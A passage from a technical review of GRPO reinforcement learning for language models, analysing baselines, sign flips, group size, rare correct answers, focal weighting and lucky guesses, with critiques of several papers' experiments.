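The cancellation applies to many updates computed from the same model, but in training each update changes the model that produces the next responses. If a run of unlucky batches cuts A's share of responses from 50 to 5 percent, the factor π(1 − π) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the average push back toward A is about a fifth as strong. Two thirds of groups of eight then contain no A response at all, so the model can still recover, but slowly. A higher learning rate makes such a drop more likely, because a single unlucky batch moves the model further before the next one can correct it.

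When two behaviors have equal success rates, training favors neither on average, so nothing restores the original mix after chance shifts it. The model can lose one of them without any change in accuracy. Fully random rewards would produce the same kind of drift.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how the baseline affects this kind of early commitment. They worked mostly with bandits, problems in which the learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and sees its reward. A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive weight, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. They call this committal behavior. A high baseline does the opposite, so the learner keeps trying alternatives for longer.

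In one experiment by Chung and colleagues, the two actions gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the zero-reward action became more likely whenever the learner chose it. In 100 trials at each of three step sizes, the share that settled on the zero-reward action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the step size increased.

A baseline can change how readily the learner commits to an action without changing how noisy its updates are. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value produce equally noisy updates. In an experiment with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one got stuck on the second best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and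 the second-best action then becomes more likely each time the learner picks it.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the model's true expected reward works well as a baseline. As one action comes to dominate, the expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so its advantage shrinks toward zero. The probability of the other actions then falls slowly enough that the learner keeps sampling them. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 when it uses this baseline, and that it can fail to without one. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so reduced variance cannot explain the difference.

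But convergence can take a very long time. In one simulation, the learner started with 88 percent of the probability on an action worth 0.95 and needed about 8 million updates to move to one worth 0.97.

These results use the natural policy gradient, which, unlike GRPO, divides each update by the probability of the sampled action and so takes very large steps on rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better action in the two-action problem, although it can stay near the worse one for a long time under a negative baseline.

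Unlike a fixed baseline, the group mean also limits commitment. If all eight responses show B, then n_A is zero and so is the net push, no matter how many responses the checker accepts. B can gain on A only in groups where both appear and A does worse. Neither paper trained a language model, where shared parameters would make this protection less exact.

### Sign flips and the median baseline

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, attributes the weaker results of small groups partly to a different error, in which a noisy group mean lands on the wrong side of a response's reward and flips the sign of its advantage. Training then discourages a response it should have encouraged, or the reverse.

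To measure such flips, Kim drew 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and used the mean of all 128 as the reference baseline. Kim then recomputed the signs from random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 responses. In all three combinations of model and dataset, the signs disagreed with the reference most often for subsets of 2 and 4.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a mean baseline cannot flip the sign of a response's advantage in a mixed group, because the mean lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every accepted response is above it and every rejected one is below. A silent group loses the signal but does not reverse it. The wrong pushes in the table above arise even though every individual sign is correct.

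The rewards Kim used make the flips possible. According to the paper's appendix, an answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, earns 2 for an exact match with the reference, 1.5 for the same number written differently, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70 percent of a model's responses earn 2, 5 percent earn 1.5 and 25 percent earn 0. The expected reward is 1.475, so a response that earns 1.5 should get an advantage of +0.025. In a group of four where the other three responses earn 2, the mean is 1.875 and its advantage is −0.375, which penalizes a correct answer for its format. This happens to 34 percent of responses that earn 1.5.

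For Math-500, a set of harder problems, the accuracy reward is either 0 or 2, and a combined version adds one point for putting the answer in a box. The accuracy reward alone could not produce true flips, so any disagreement with the reference sign would have to come from the zeros in silent groups.

Kim also tested whether flips do damage by training Qwen3-1.7B with groups of eight and reversing the signs of a random share of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as that share rose, and reversing 5 percent of the signs lowered it by about 4 percent. Random reversals at that rate shrink the average update by 10 percent but don't change its direction. So errors that cancel on average can still reduce accuracy in a run of limited length.

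The test probably exaggerates the harm from natural flips, though, because it flips large advantages as often as small ones. A noisy mean flips a sign only when the response's reward lies between the noisy mean and the true one, so the correct advantage is smaller in magnitude than the error in the mean.

Kim's remedy is to sample an odd number of responses and subtract their median reward from each reward. A single unusual reward affects the median less than it affects the mean. The program then divides each difference by the sum of a tiny constant ε and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the rewards from their median.

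On GSM8K with two training responses per prompt, the median version raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 78.90 to 83.54 percent and added 16 percent to the training time. Ordinary GRPO reached 84.53 percent with eight responses but took about three times as long to train. At eight responses, the median version's advantage was only 0.07 percentage points.

With 0/1 marks, the method works differently from how Kim describes it. The median of an odd-sized group is the majority's mark, so most responses are at distance zero from it and the MAD is always zero. All majority responses get an advantage of zero, whereas Kim expects exactly one zero per group. Each minority response gets +1/ε or −1/ε, which is 10,000 in magnitude if ε is 0.0001. AdamW can compensate for a constant factor of that size, but the factor varies with the GSM8K rewards. The MAD is zero in groups where most responses earn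 the same reward and positive in groups with more varied rewards, so the formula gives the more varied groups almost no weight by comparison.

With 0/1 marks, using the median as the baseline still gives an average update in the right direction. For three responses and no division, the median's weight on ∇p is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at p = 0.1 and 0.50 at p = 0.5, while the mean's weight is 2/3 at both values. But with the median, the advantages need not sum to zero. If three responses all show behavior B and the checker accepts one, that response gets an advantage of 1 and the other two get 0, so B gains credit without being compared to A.

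It is uncertain whether fewer flips explain the gain in accuracy. The extra sampling could also explain it, because larger groups more often contain both correct and incorrect responses. For a model that solves a problem 80 percent of the time, this happens in 32 percent of groups of two, 48 percent of groups of three, and 59 percent of groups of four. Kim tested this explanation with a control that drew an extra response but kept the mean, and it reached only 79.68 percent. The comparison may not be equal, because the control used three samples per prompt, while the paper lists the median run as using three in one table and four in another.

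With four training responses, both tables list five samples, and the median scores 84.01 percent against the control's 80.36, so extra sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The median also changes which responses affect training. When most answers are right, it gives them zero credit and gives the wrong ones negative credit. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of having fewer flips. Another comparison, which adds a formatting score to the reward, can't settle the question because its caption describes the numbers as placeholders.

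### Graded rewards and noisy scores

Any reward with more than two levels makes sign flips possible and can make dividing by the standard deviation more harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that recommend films, books and music. The data come from Reddit threads in which several people answer one request. For a film request, the model writes eight lists of titles, and a title earns credit if someone in the thread suggested it.

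Averaging the credit over everyone who replied produces fractional rewards. Suppose one list names a title that 1 of 40 people suggested, and the other seven lists score zero at that position. The reward is only 1/40, but the group's standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so dividing by it gives an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the title. Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid this inflation because they keep the divisor within the narrow range described earlier.

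In one run with averaged rewards, a Llama model became unstable after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on averaged rewards with added controls on list length. Li and colleagues describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

The usual method for this task avoids fractions by scoring all eight lists against the titles from one randomly drawn person. The draw then accounts for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. Writing more lists doesn't help, because every list in the group is scored against the same person's titles. Doubling the number to 16 brought no improvement. Refilling the batch with mixed groups helped little and tripled the time per step.

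Li and colleagues instead give a title full credit if anyone in the thread suggested it, and they sample each request equally often. Their models needed only 25 to 53 percent as many steps to match the validation score the standard method reached at 2,000 steps. This reward changes the target somewhat, since a title with one supporter counts as much as a title with 40. A cleaner test kept the standard reward and averaged the advantages over everyone who replied, which removes the sampling noise without changing the average update. This raised recall, the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list, by 0.93 percentage points.

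Much of the benefit was faster training. After both methods had trained until neither improved, the gap in recall on film requests was 0.14 points for a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.83 for a 4-billion one and 0.08 for a 9-billion one. Only the gap for the 4-billion model was statistically significant. This fits the argument that noise which cancels on average mainly slows training.

Scores from another language model add noise to each response's own reward. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive how often such noise leaves an advantage with the right sign. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability is

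Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the scoring errors. If the two variances are equal, the sign is right 86 percent of the time in a group of eight and 84 percent of the time in a very large group. More responses improve the estimate of the mean but do not reduce the error in each response's own score.

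Some of this error may not be random. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of people and produced 55 rewordings of each that kept the content the same. Gemini-3-Flash, one of three judge models, always gave identical text the same score, but changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travelers could change the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. If the judge consistently scores one order higher, training can teach the model to use that order, and averaging over more updates will reinforce it.

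### Borrowing information from outside the group

Several methods use marks from other prompts or earlier steps to improve the baseline or to adjust the advantages.

Shrinkage baselines mix the mean for the prompt with the mean for the rest of the batch. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, adapt the idea from James and Stein's classic result that estimating many averages together can beat estimating each one separately. Their baseline is

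(1 − λ) × (mean of the prompt's other responses) + λ × (mean of the other prompts)

The program sets λ from the data. λ is larger when the prompt means are noisy and smaller when success rates differ widely between prompts. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the batch is large, the best λ is 0.67 for two responses per prompt, 0.40 for four and 0.22 for eight. The baseline's mean squared error falls by the same fractions. Because the baseline never uses the reward of the response being scored, the update stays unbiased.

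A shrinkage baseline also lets the model learn from silent groups. With λ = 0.4 and a batch mean of 0.5, each response in a group of four gets an advantage of +0.2 if all four are accepted and −0.2 if all four are rejected. But if all four accepted responses show B, B gains without any comparison to A. A group-mean baseline would have prevented this by giving each response an advantage of zero.

HA-DW, the reweighting method that Yang and colleagues propose, keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across recent batches and compares it with the share of accepted responses in the current group. If the share is below C, meaning the prompt is relatively hard, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of accepted responses by e^M and those of rejected ones by e^(−M), where M is the distance between the share and C. If the share is above C, it swaps the two factors. It then scales the result by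 a constant.

For a group of eight with one accepted response and C = 0.5, a factor of 1.45 raises the accepted response's GRPO advantage from 2.65 to 3.85, and a factor of 0.69 shrinks each rejected response's from −0.38 to −0.26, before the constant is applied. The advantages now add up to about +2, so the behaviors in the group gain on balance, much as they would under a lower baseline. HA-DW thus makes training more committal, in Chung and colleagues' sense, on hard prompts and less committal on easy ones.

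A third possibility is to keep a running average of each prompt's own rewards. Four visits to a prompt with eight responses each supply 32 rewards, which halves the standard error of the baseline compared with a single visit. This doesn't help in a run that uses each prompt only once. The average also lags behind the model, so the baseline stays too low while the model improves, which encourages commitment.

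The program can also draw more samples for some prompts than for others, but which prompts should get more depends on the goal. To estimate success rates as precisely as possible overall, it should make the number of responses proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. A prompt with p = 0.5 then gets about 1.7 times as many responses as one with p = 0.1. To avoid groups whose responses all get the same reward, it should give the extra samples to the hardest and easiest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada*'s stopping rules serve the second goal.

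*GPG* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for the whole batch, sampling until at least 60 percent of the groups are mixed. It also divides the batch's total update by the number of mixed groups instead of all groups, which makes each step larger when many groups are not mixed.

| Method | Extra responses | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage baseline (Zeng and colleagues) | none | GSM8K, 4 responses per prompt | 56.5% | 57.3% |
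| HA-DW (Yang and colleagues) | none | five math benchmarks | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Dividing by mixed groups only (Chu and colleagues) | none | five math benchmarks | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| Adding the 60 percent rule (Chu and colleagues) | whenever too few groups are mixed | five math benchmarks | 47.8% | 48.3% |

The rows use different models and training data, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. The shrinkage result is the best supported because it averages five random seeds and is compared with the best of five other baselines. Zeng and colleagues also measured the noise directly and found that shrinkage reduced the variance of the update by 11 to 67 percent across four experiments. But the better baseline did not make up for having fewer samples, since it reached 57.3 percent with four responses per prompt, while the best of the other methods reached 58.3 percent with eight.

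HA-DW's extra weight on rare successes and rare failures probably matters more than its running estimate. When Yang and colleagues replaced that estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, average accuracy was still between 47.8 and 48.1 percent, so most of the gain does not seem to depend on the estimate.

The largest gain in the table is weak evidence about baseline noise. Dividing by mixed groups changes the size of the step, by a factor that ranged from 1.5 to 4, but not its direction. Two of the five benchmarks are also very small. Solving two more problems on AIME and four more on AMC, another American contest, accounts for 3.3 of the 3.9 points gained.

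Most of these experiments measured little besides accuracy, which is not enough to determine which behaviors gained credit. Yang and colleagues also tracked response length and found that HA-DW led to longer responses. In the recommendation study, the new reward improved recall more for popular titles than for obscure ones, and two judge models rated the lists as at least as precise as before.

Zheng and colleagues measured both how useful a travel plan is overall and how fairly it treats the people in the group. Training with each of three common ways of scoring plans with a judge model raised usefulness but lowered the fairness score from 48.1 to between 46.2 and 46.6. Their own method, which removes one source of noise by fixing each traveler's weight before any plan is scored, raised fairness to 49.8. However, it also gives more weight to travelers whose needs are hard to meet, so the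 improvement may come from that weighting rather than from the reduced noise.

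## Rare correct answers and the experiments that vary group size

Most of the results so far concern accuracy, the chance that a single response is correct. But a model can become more accurate on a question while becoming less likely to give some of its correct answers, such as a solution by an unusual method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this loss to group size, because a group of ordinary size often contains correct and incorrect responses but none of the rare correct ones. Experiments that vary group size should help test this, but they disagree about which size works best, largely because they hold different things fixed.

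### How a correct answer can become rarer as accuracy rises

Suppose a model solves a question by a common correct method 75 percent of the time and by a rare correct method 5 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20 percent. As in the earlier simple model, each of these three behaviors has one adjustable number, and the behavior's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number.

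Suppose a group of eight has six common correct responses and two wrong ones. Without the standard-deviation division, each correct response has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. At a learning rate of 1, the common method's number rises by 6 × 0.25/8, or 0.19, and the wrong answer's number falls by the same amount. The rare method's number does not change. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 percent, but the rare method's probability has fallen from 5.0 to 4.5 percent.

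The rescaling hurts the rare method because the common method started out far more probable than the wrong answer, so the common method's gain outweighs the wrong answer's loss. On a hard question, the rescaling helps the rare method. If the common correct method starts at 25 percent, the rare correct method at 5 percent and the wrong answer at 70 percent, a group of two common correct responses and six wrong ones raises the rare method to 5.4 percent. In this model, rare methods therefore lose probability mainly on questions that are already usually answered correctly.

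Sampling the rare method does not fully prevent its decline. If one of the six correct responses in the first group had used it, its probability would still have fallen, to 4.7 percent, because the other five would have reinforced the common method. In a very large group, where all three behaviors appear in exact proportion to their probabilities, it falls to 4.6 percent. Most of the decline in this example therefore comes from the training objective, which gives more total credit to correct methods that are already common and has no term for keeping several of them. In a real language model, where methods share parameters, reinforcing one can also strengthen another.

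Plyusov and colleagues prove a similar result for a single update on a list of separate actions. The total probability of correct actions can grow while the probability of the unsampled correct ones shrinks. Their formula combines the rescaling described above with a direct downward push on every unsampled action when the sampled rewards are positive on balance. The push disappears in the simple model here because GRPO's advantages sum to zero.

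### The tail-miss probability

Let p be the success rate on a prompt, including its rare correct responses, and let τ be the probability of those rare correct responses. Each response is then rare and correct with probability τ, correct but not rare with probability p − τ, or wrong with probability 1 − p.

A group of G responses contains no rare correct one with probability (1 − τ)^G. Some of these groups are silent and change nothing. All their responses are correct in other ways with probability (p − τ)^G, or all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Subtracting both leaves the groups that update the model without a rare correct response:

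tail-miss probability = (1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives values for a prompt with p = 0.5.

| Group size | Tail-miss probability, τ = 0.05 | Share of mixed groups that miss, τ = 0.05 | Tail-miss probability, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 44% | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 19% | 0.72 |

For τ = 0.05, the probability peaks at 0.72 with groups of five. Smaller groups are more often silent, and larger ones are more likely to include a rare correct response. When the correct response is rarer, the peak is higher and comes at a larger group size.

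Among mixed groups, however, the share that miss the rare correct responses falls steadily as groups grow. A mixed pair misses them nine times out of ten, so small groups protect them only because they more often give no training signal. This protection disappears if the program uses the saved computation to sample more groups. On prompts like this one, 512 responses contain on average 115 tail-miss groups at size 2, 42 at size 8 and 3 at size 32.

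Frequent misses do not bias the average update. Like the early luck described in the previous section, they do lasting harm only if later updates build on them.

Plyusov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. They took the design from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *BroRL* argues for large groups. The correct actions started with 63 percent of the total probability. One started out more likely than the other 9,999, which were all equally likely, so almost any preference among them had to begin by chance.

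They ran 1,000 updates at each group size, from 2 up to 131,072. The total probability of correct actions rose at every size. They also tracked how much of their original probability the correct actions kept, without letting one action's gain offset another's loss. This retained probability collapsed at intermediate group sizes but stayed higher at small and large ones. Only groups of 131,072, for which the tail-miss probability of a given action is below 0.001, kept nearly all of it throughout.

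Since the number of updates was fixed, the largest groups used 65,536 times as many samples as the smallest. The smallest groups retained more but also gained accuracy slowly. The simulation probably also overstates how fast probability concentrates, because its objective multiplies each advantage by the action's current probability, which favors actions that are already likely. GRPO instead uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Plyusov and colleagues caution against applying the simulated group sizes to language models.

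### Pass@1 and pass@256

For language models, the usual test of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. (This k is not the number of correct responses in a training group.) Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A question with a success rate of 1 percent has a pass@256 of 92 percent, and one with a success rate of 0.1 percent has a pass@256 of 23 percent. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures how many questions the model can still solve at all.

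Pass@256 is therefore an indirect measure of lost methods. In the first example above, the rare method became less likely but accuracy rose, so pass@256 on that question also rose. Pass@256 falls only if the success rate on some question drops close to zero. This could happen if a method that is rare on one question is the only one that works on another.

A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues shows that training on some problems can reduce the chance of solving others. They trained a model with about 3 million parameters to find the shortest path through a maze. Each maze had only one sequence of moves that counted as correct, so groups could not miss an alternative correct answer. Even so, pass@k on new mazes often dropped early in GRPO training before recovering.

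After 20,000 updates, pass@256 was 67.3 percent with groups of 4, 73.4 percent with groups of 8 and 76.9 percent with groups of 128. Unlike in the simulation, it did not dip at intermediate sizes. The larger groups also trained on more data, because the number of updates was fixed and groups of 128 used 32 times as many responses as groups of 4.

The dip did appear when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 39,202 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and, for pass@256, over three tests outside mathematics. The last column shows how much training raised the negative log-likelihood per token of 1,263 correct responses that were unusual for the untrained model. A higher number means training made these responses less likely.

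| Group size | Math pass@1 | Math pass@256 | Other tests, pass@256 | Rise for rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 0.52 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size, while math pass@256 is lowest with groups of 8. The drop in pass@256 from groups of 2 to groups of 8 appears on all six mathematics benchmarks, but more than half of it comes from two AIME contests with 30 problems each. The rise of 0.68 in per-token negative log-likelihood means the typical token in a rare correct response became about half as likely.

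Every run used the same problems for ten epochs (passes through the data), so runs with groups of 32 generated far more responses than runs with groups of 2. Plyusov and colleagues list a batch size of 256 without saying whether it counts prompts or responses, and they picked checkpoints by pass@1. The compared models may therefore also differ in how many updates they received.

They attribute the high pass@256 of groups of 2 to the model changing slowly, because so many pairs give no learning signal. But that run achieved 96 percent of the pass@1 gain of groups of 8, so the model had still changed considerably. One possible explanation is that most of the accuracy gain comes early, and further training mainly concentrates the model on fewer solutions.

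### Focal weighting

Plyusov and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the group size. Focal weighting multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of correct responses, G is the group size and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0.5, a group of eight keeps 94 percent of its update with one correct response, 71 percent with four and 35 percent with seven. The name comes from focal loss, an older technique for training image-recognition systems that reduces the weight of easy examples.

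The method treats all correct responses in a group alike, without identifying rare ones, and changes only the balance between prompts. In very large groups, GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) on ∇p becomes 1/√p when γ = 0.5, so training maximizes 2√p instead of 2 arcsin √p. This change does not average out over many updates. It reduces the influence of prompts that the model mostly solves, which are the kind on which the rare method declined in the simple example.

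With groups of eight, focal weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's math pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent and its pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 had roughly the same pass@256 and a better pass@1, but it used four times as many responses per prompt. Plyusov and colleagues also tested focal weighting with two other training methods and two other models. Math pass@256 rose in all nine combinations of method and model, by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

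They tried three values of γ and chose among them by pass@1, while the unweighted method got only one attempt. Choosing among three values can't explain the main pass@256 result, because all three gave between 70.3 and 70.7 percent. Their significance tests resample responses from models already trained, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

A comparison on 97 training prompts gives more direct evidence that the weighting preserves rare answers. It used the five correct responses to each prompt that the untrained model was least likely to produce. The model trained with focal weighting gave these responses a higher total probability than the GRPO model did on 89 of the prompts. On 77 prompts, it gave them a larger share of the total probability of all the correct responses collected for that prompt.

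Simpler changes also recover much of the lost coverage. Cutting the learning rate by about a third, while keeping groups of eight, raised math pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2 percent and pass@1 to 37.8 percent. Adding a small KL penalty brought pass@256 to 72.0 percent, with pass@1 at 37.2 percent. The dip at groups of eight therefore depends heavily on settings other than group size, and a sweep at a single learning rate can't show how much of it comes from missed answers. On the tests outside mathematics, the lower learning rate helped much less, reaching 57.9 percent compared with 63.3 percent for focal weighting.

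### Training with two responses per prompt

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO does not need an accurate baseline. They start from the contrast derived earlier, s̄₊ − s̄₋, between the correct and wrong responses to one prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, has the same structure with one response on each side. In their view, a larger group only averages more responses into each side, so two responses per prompt are enough if the batch contains enough prompts to keep the noise down.

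The contrast can also reduce noise by itself. The gradients of two responses to the same prompt probably share some random variation, and subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the shared part. If both gradients have the same variance, their difference is less noisy than the correct response's gradient alone only when their correlation is above ½. Wu and colleagues argue that the correlation should be substantial because both responses come from the same model and prompt, but they do not report measuring it.

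Groups of 2 and 16 differ in scaling as well as noise, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts only in the larger groups. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the scaling difference and call it a design choice.

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, training with groups of 2 achieved 98.1 percent of the performance of training with groups of 16, using 12.5 percent of the responses and 21 percent of the training time. Both versions trained for ten epochs on the same 7,500 problems and used 512 responses per batch, from either 32 prompts with 16 responses each or 256 prompts with 2 each. The version with groups of 2 therefore made an eighth as many updates, about 290 instead of 2,340, and Wu and colleagues raised its learning rate eightfold to compensate. The experiment shows that this combination of settings works, but it does not isolate the effect of group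 size.

The 98.1 percent is a ratio of final scores, so it includes what the models could do before training. Averaged over five training setups and five benchmarks, pass@1 was 22.4 percent before training, 38.3 percent after training with groups of 2 and 39.4 percent with groups of 16. Groups of 2 produced 94 percent of the improvement that groups of 16 did. Pass@32 was almost identical for the two group sizes, at 57.7 and 57.8 percent.

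The sweep by Plyusov and colleagues found a similar result for pass@1, which was 36.2 percent with groups of 2 and 38.4 percent with groups of 16. The gap can be larger on other tasks. In Kim's experiments on grade-school problems, ordinary GRPO scored more than five points lower with two responses per group than with eight.

A small group is less likely to include a correct answer to a hard prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that spreading a fixed number of attempts over several epochs is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as making them all at once, if the model does not get worse. But their experiment fixed the number of epochs, so each prompt got 160 attempts with groups of 16 and only 20 with groups of 2. At a constant success rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one correct answer during training is 80 percent with 160 attempts and 18 percent with 20.

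The evaluation is also poorly suited to detecting lost answers. It stops at pass@32 and samples at a temperature of 0.7, drawing each token from at most the 20 likeliest and only from those within the top 80 percent of the probability. These settings remove many of the unusual responses needed to test coverage. Plyusov and colleagues instead sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. Wu and colleagues also scored only the final results, so their experiment cannot show whether groups of 2 change how sound, varied or confident the model's reasoning is.

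### Fixing the prompts, the responses or the updates

Three more experiments compare group sizes under other constraints. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the game Snake through a text display. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to classical control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

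| Experiment | Group sizes | Held fixed | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plyusov and colleagues, mazes | 4 to 128 | updates | 128 |
| Plyusov and colleagues, mathematics | 2 to 32 | prompts and epochs | 32 on pass@1, 2 on pass@256 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 and 16 | prompts, epochs, responses per batch | 16 by a little on pass@1 |
| Tan and colleagues, by data | 4 to 32 | prompts | 32 |
| Tan and colleagues, by compute | 4 to 32 | compute | small at low budgets, large at high ones |
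| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 32 to 512 | total responses | 32 at suitable learning rates |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | 8 by default | environment steps | smaller groups |

Training with larger groups gives better accuracy in every experiment that fixes the prompts or the updates, which is unsurprising because larger groups also get more responses. In Tan and colleagues' comparison by data, groups of 32 used eight times as many responses per prompt as groups of 4. Wu and colleagues similarly found that training reward followed the total number of responses in a separate test without the standard-deviation division.

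When Tan and colleagues compared runs at equal compute, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups did better at high ones. They explain this as a trade-off, since larger groups make updates less noisy but use more compute to generate the extra responses. The order of the problems may also contribute. They sorted their training problems from easy to hard, so later batches would produce more silent groups, especially when groups are small. They measured only the error rate on held-out problems, so their results don't show whether the best size for accuracy is also the best for coverage.

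Creus Castanyer and colleagues fixed the total at 6,144 games of Snake and used one group per update, so a group size of 32 allowed 192 updates and a group size of 512 allowed only 12. At a learning rate of one millionth, the sizes performed similarly. At intermediate rates, the smaller groups performed better. On the easiest level, raising the rate to five millionths increased the final score of groups of 32 from 0.587 to 0.900, on a scale from −1 to 1. At ten millionths, returns fell sharply toward zero.

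This mainly tests how many updates to make from a fixed amount of play. With one group per update, the group is the whole batch, so its size determines both the baseline and the noise of the entire step. In the usual setup for mathematics, a batch combines many groups, so a developer can shrink the groups without shrinking the batch. The games in a Snake group also start from different positions, so the group average is not taken over attempts at exactly the same problem.

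The same difficulty affects the control tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues gave each run a budget of 1 million environment steps and formed groups from episodes that ran in parallel. Smaller groups did better, even when the researchers controlled for how often the model was updated. They suspect this is because the groups mix unrelated episodes. An episode that starts in an easy position gets credit for its easy start, and adding more unrelated episodes does not turn the group average into a baseline for any one starting position. A language-model group avoids this problem because all its responses answer the same prompt.

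Hu and colleagues make a theoretical case for much larger groups. In Plyusov and colleagues' account of the argument, one update affects the total probability of correct answers in three ways. It raises the probability of sampled correct answers and lowers that of sampled wrong ones, and neither change can reduce the total. It also shifts the probability of unsampled answers, which can reduce the total, but this effect shrinks toward zero as the group grows. With a large enough group, a single update should therefore not lower the total.

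This guarantee applies to each update and doesn't account for how much compute the update uses. With the compute needed for one group of 512, a developer could instead make 16 updates with groups of 32, a trade that improved results in Snake. The guarantee also covers only the total, so a rare method can still become rarer when the group is very large, as in the example at the start of this section.

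## Lucky guesses

A correct response can be rare in its group because the model guessed. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the only correct response among sixteen may be a guess. The previous section's reason for protecting rare correct responses, that they may use an unusual method, does not apply to guesses.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO gives lucky guesses too much credit. The only correct response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, no matter how the model reached the answer.

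Wang and colleagues split the success rate p into two sources:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability that it reaches it some other way when reasoning fails. They call the part of the credit that comes from these other ways the spurious advantage. On a question with four options, a blind guess succeeds with probability p_g = 0.25. If p_r is 0.1, the success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and guesses make up 0.225/0.325, or 69 percent, of the correct responses.

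That share is probably too high for a real model. The formula assumes that the model guesses blindly whenever its reasoning fails, but faulty reasoning can also lead it to a wrong option without any guessing.

The weight of 3.87 also rarely applies to this question. A group of 16 has about five correct responses on average, each with an advantage of about 1.5. Only 1.4 percent of groups have exactly one correct response, and that response is no more likely to be a guess than any other correct response to this question. A low count is a sign of guessing only in comparisons between questions, where it suggests that p_r is small. Sixteen blind guesses would produce four correct responses on average, so a group with one has done worse than chance.

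### How often a guess succeeds

Models can also guess correctly on questions that aren't multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by the form of the answer and found that 56 percent have answers from a bounded set. The table gives the chance that a random answer of the right form is correct.

| Answer type | Share of problems | Chance that a guess succeeds |
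|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| One of a few listed items | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 44.1% | about 0% |

The 56 percent makes lucky guesses look like a larger problem than they are. On average over the whole set, these guesses succeed about 1.5 percent of the time. When p_r is again 0.1, guesses make up 30 percent of the correct responses to a problem whose answer is a small whole number, but only 4 percent when the answer is a larger whole number.

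A model could do a little better by learning which answers are common. Answering "2" to every problem scores 2.7 percent. The ten most common answers cover 20.6 percent of the problems, so picking one of them at random would succeed about 2 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues mistakenly report 20.6 percent as the score for that random pick.

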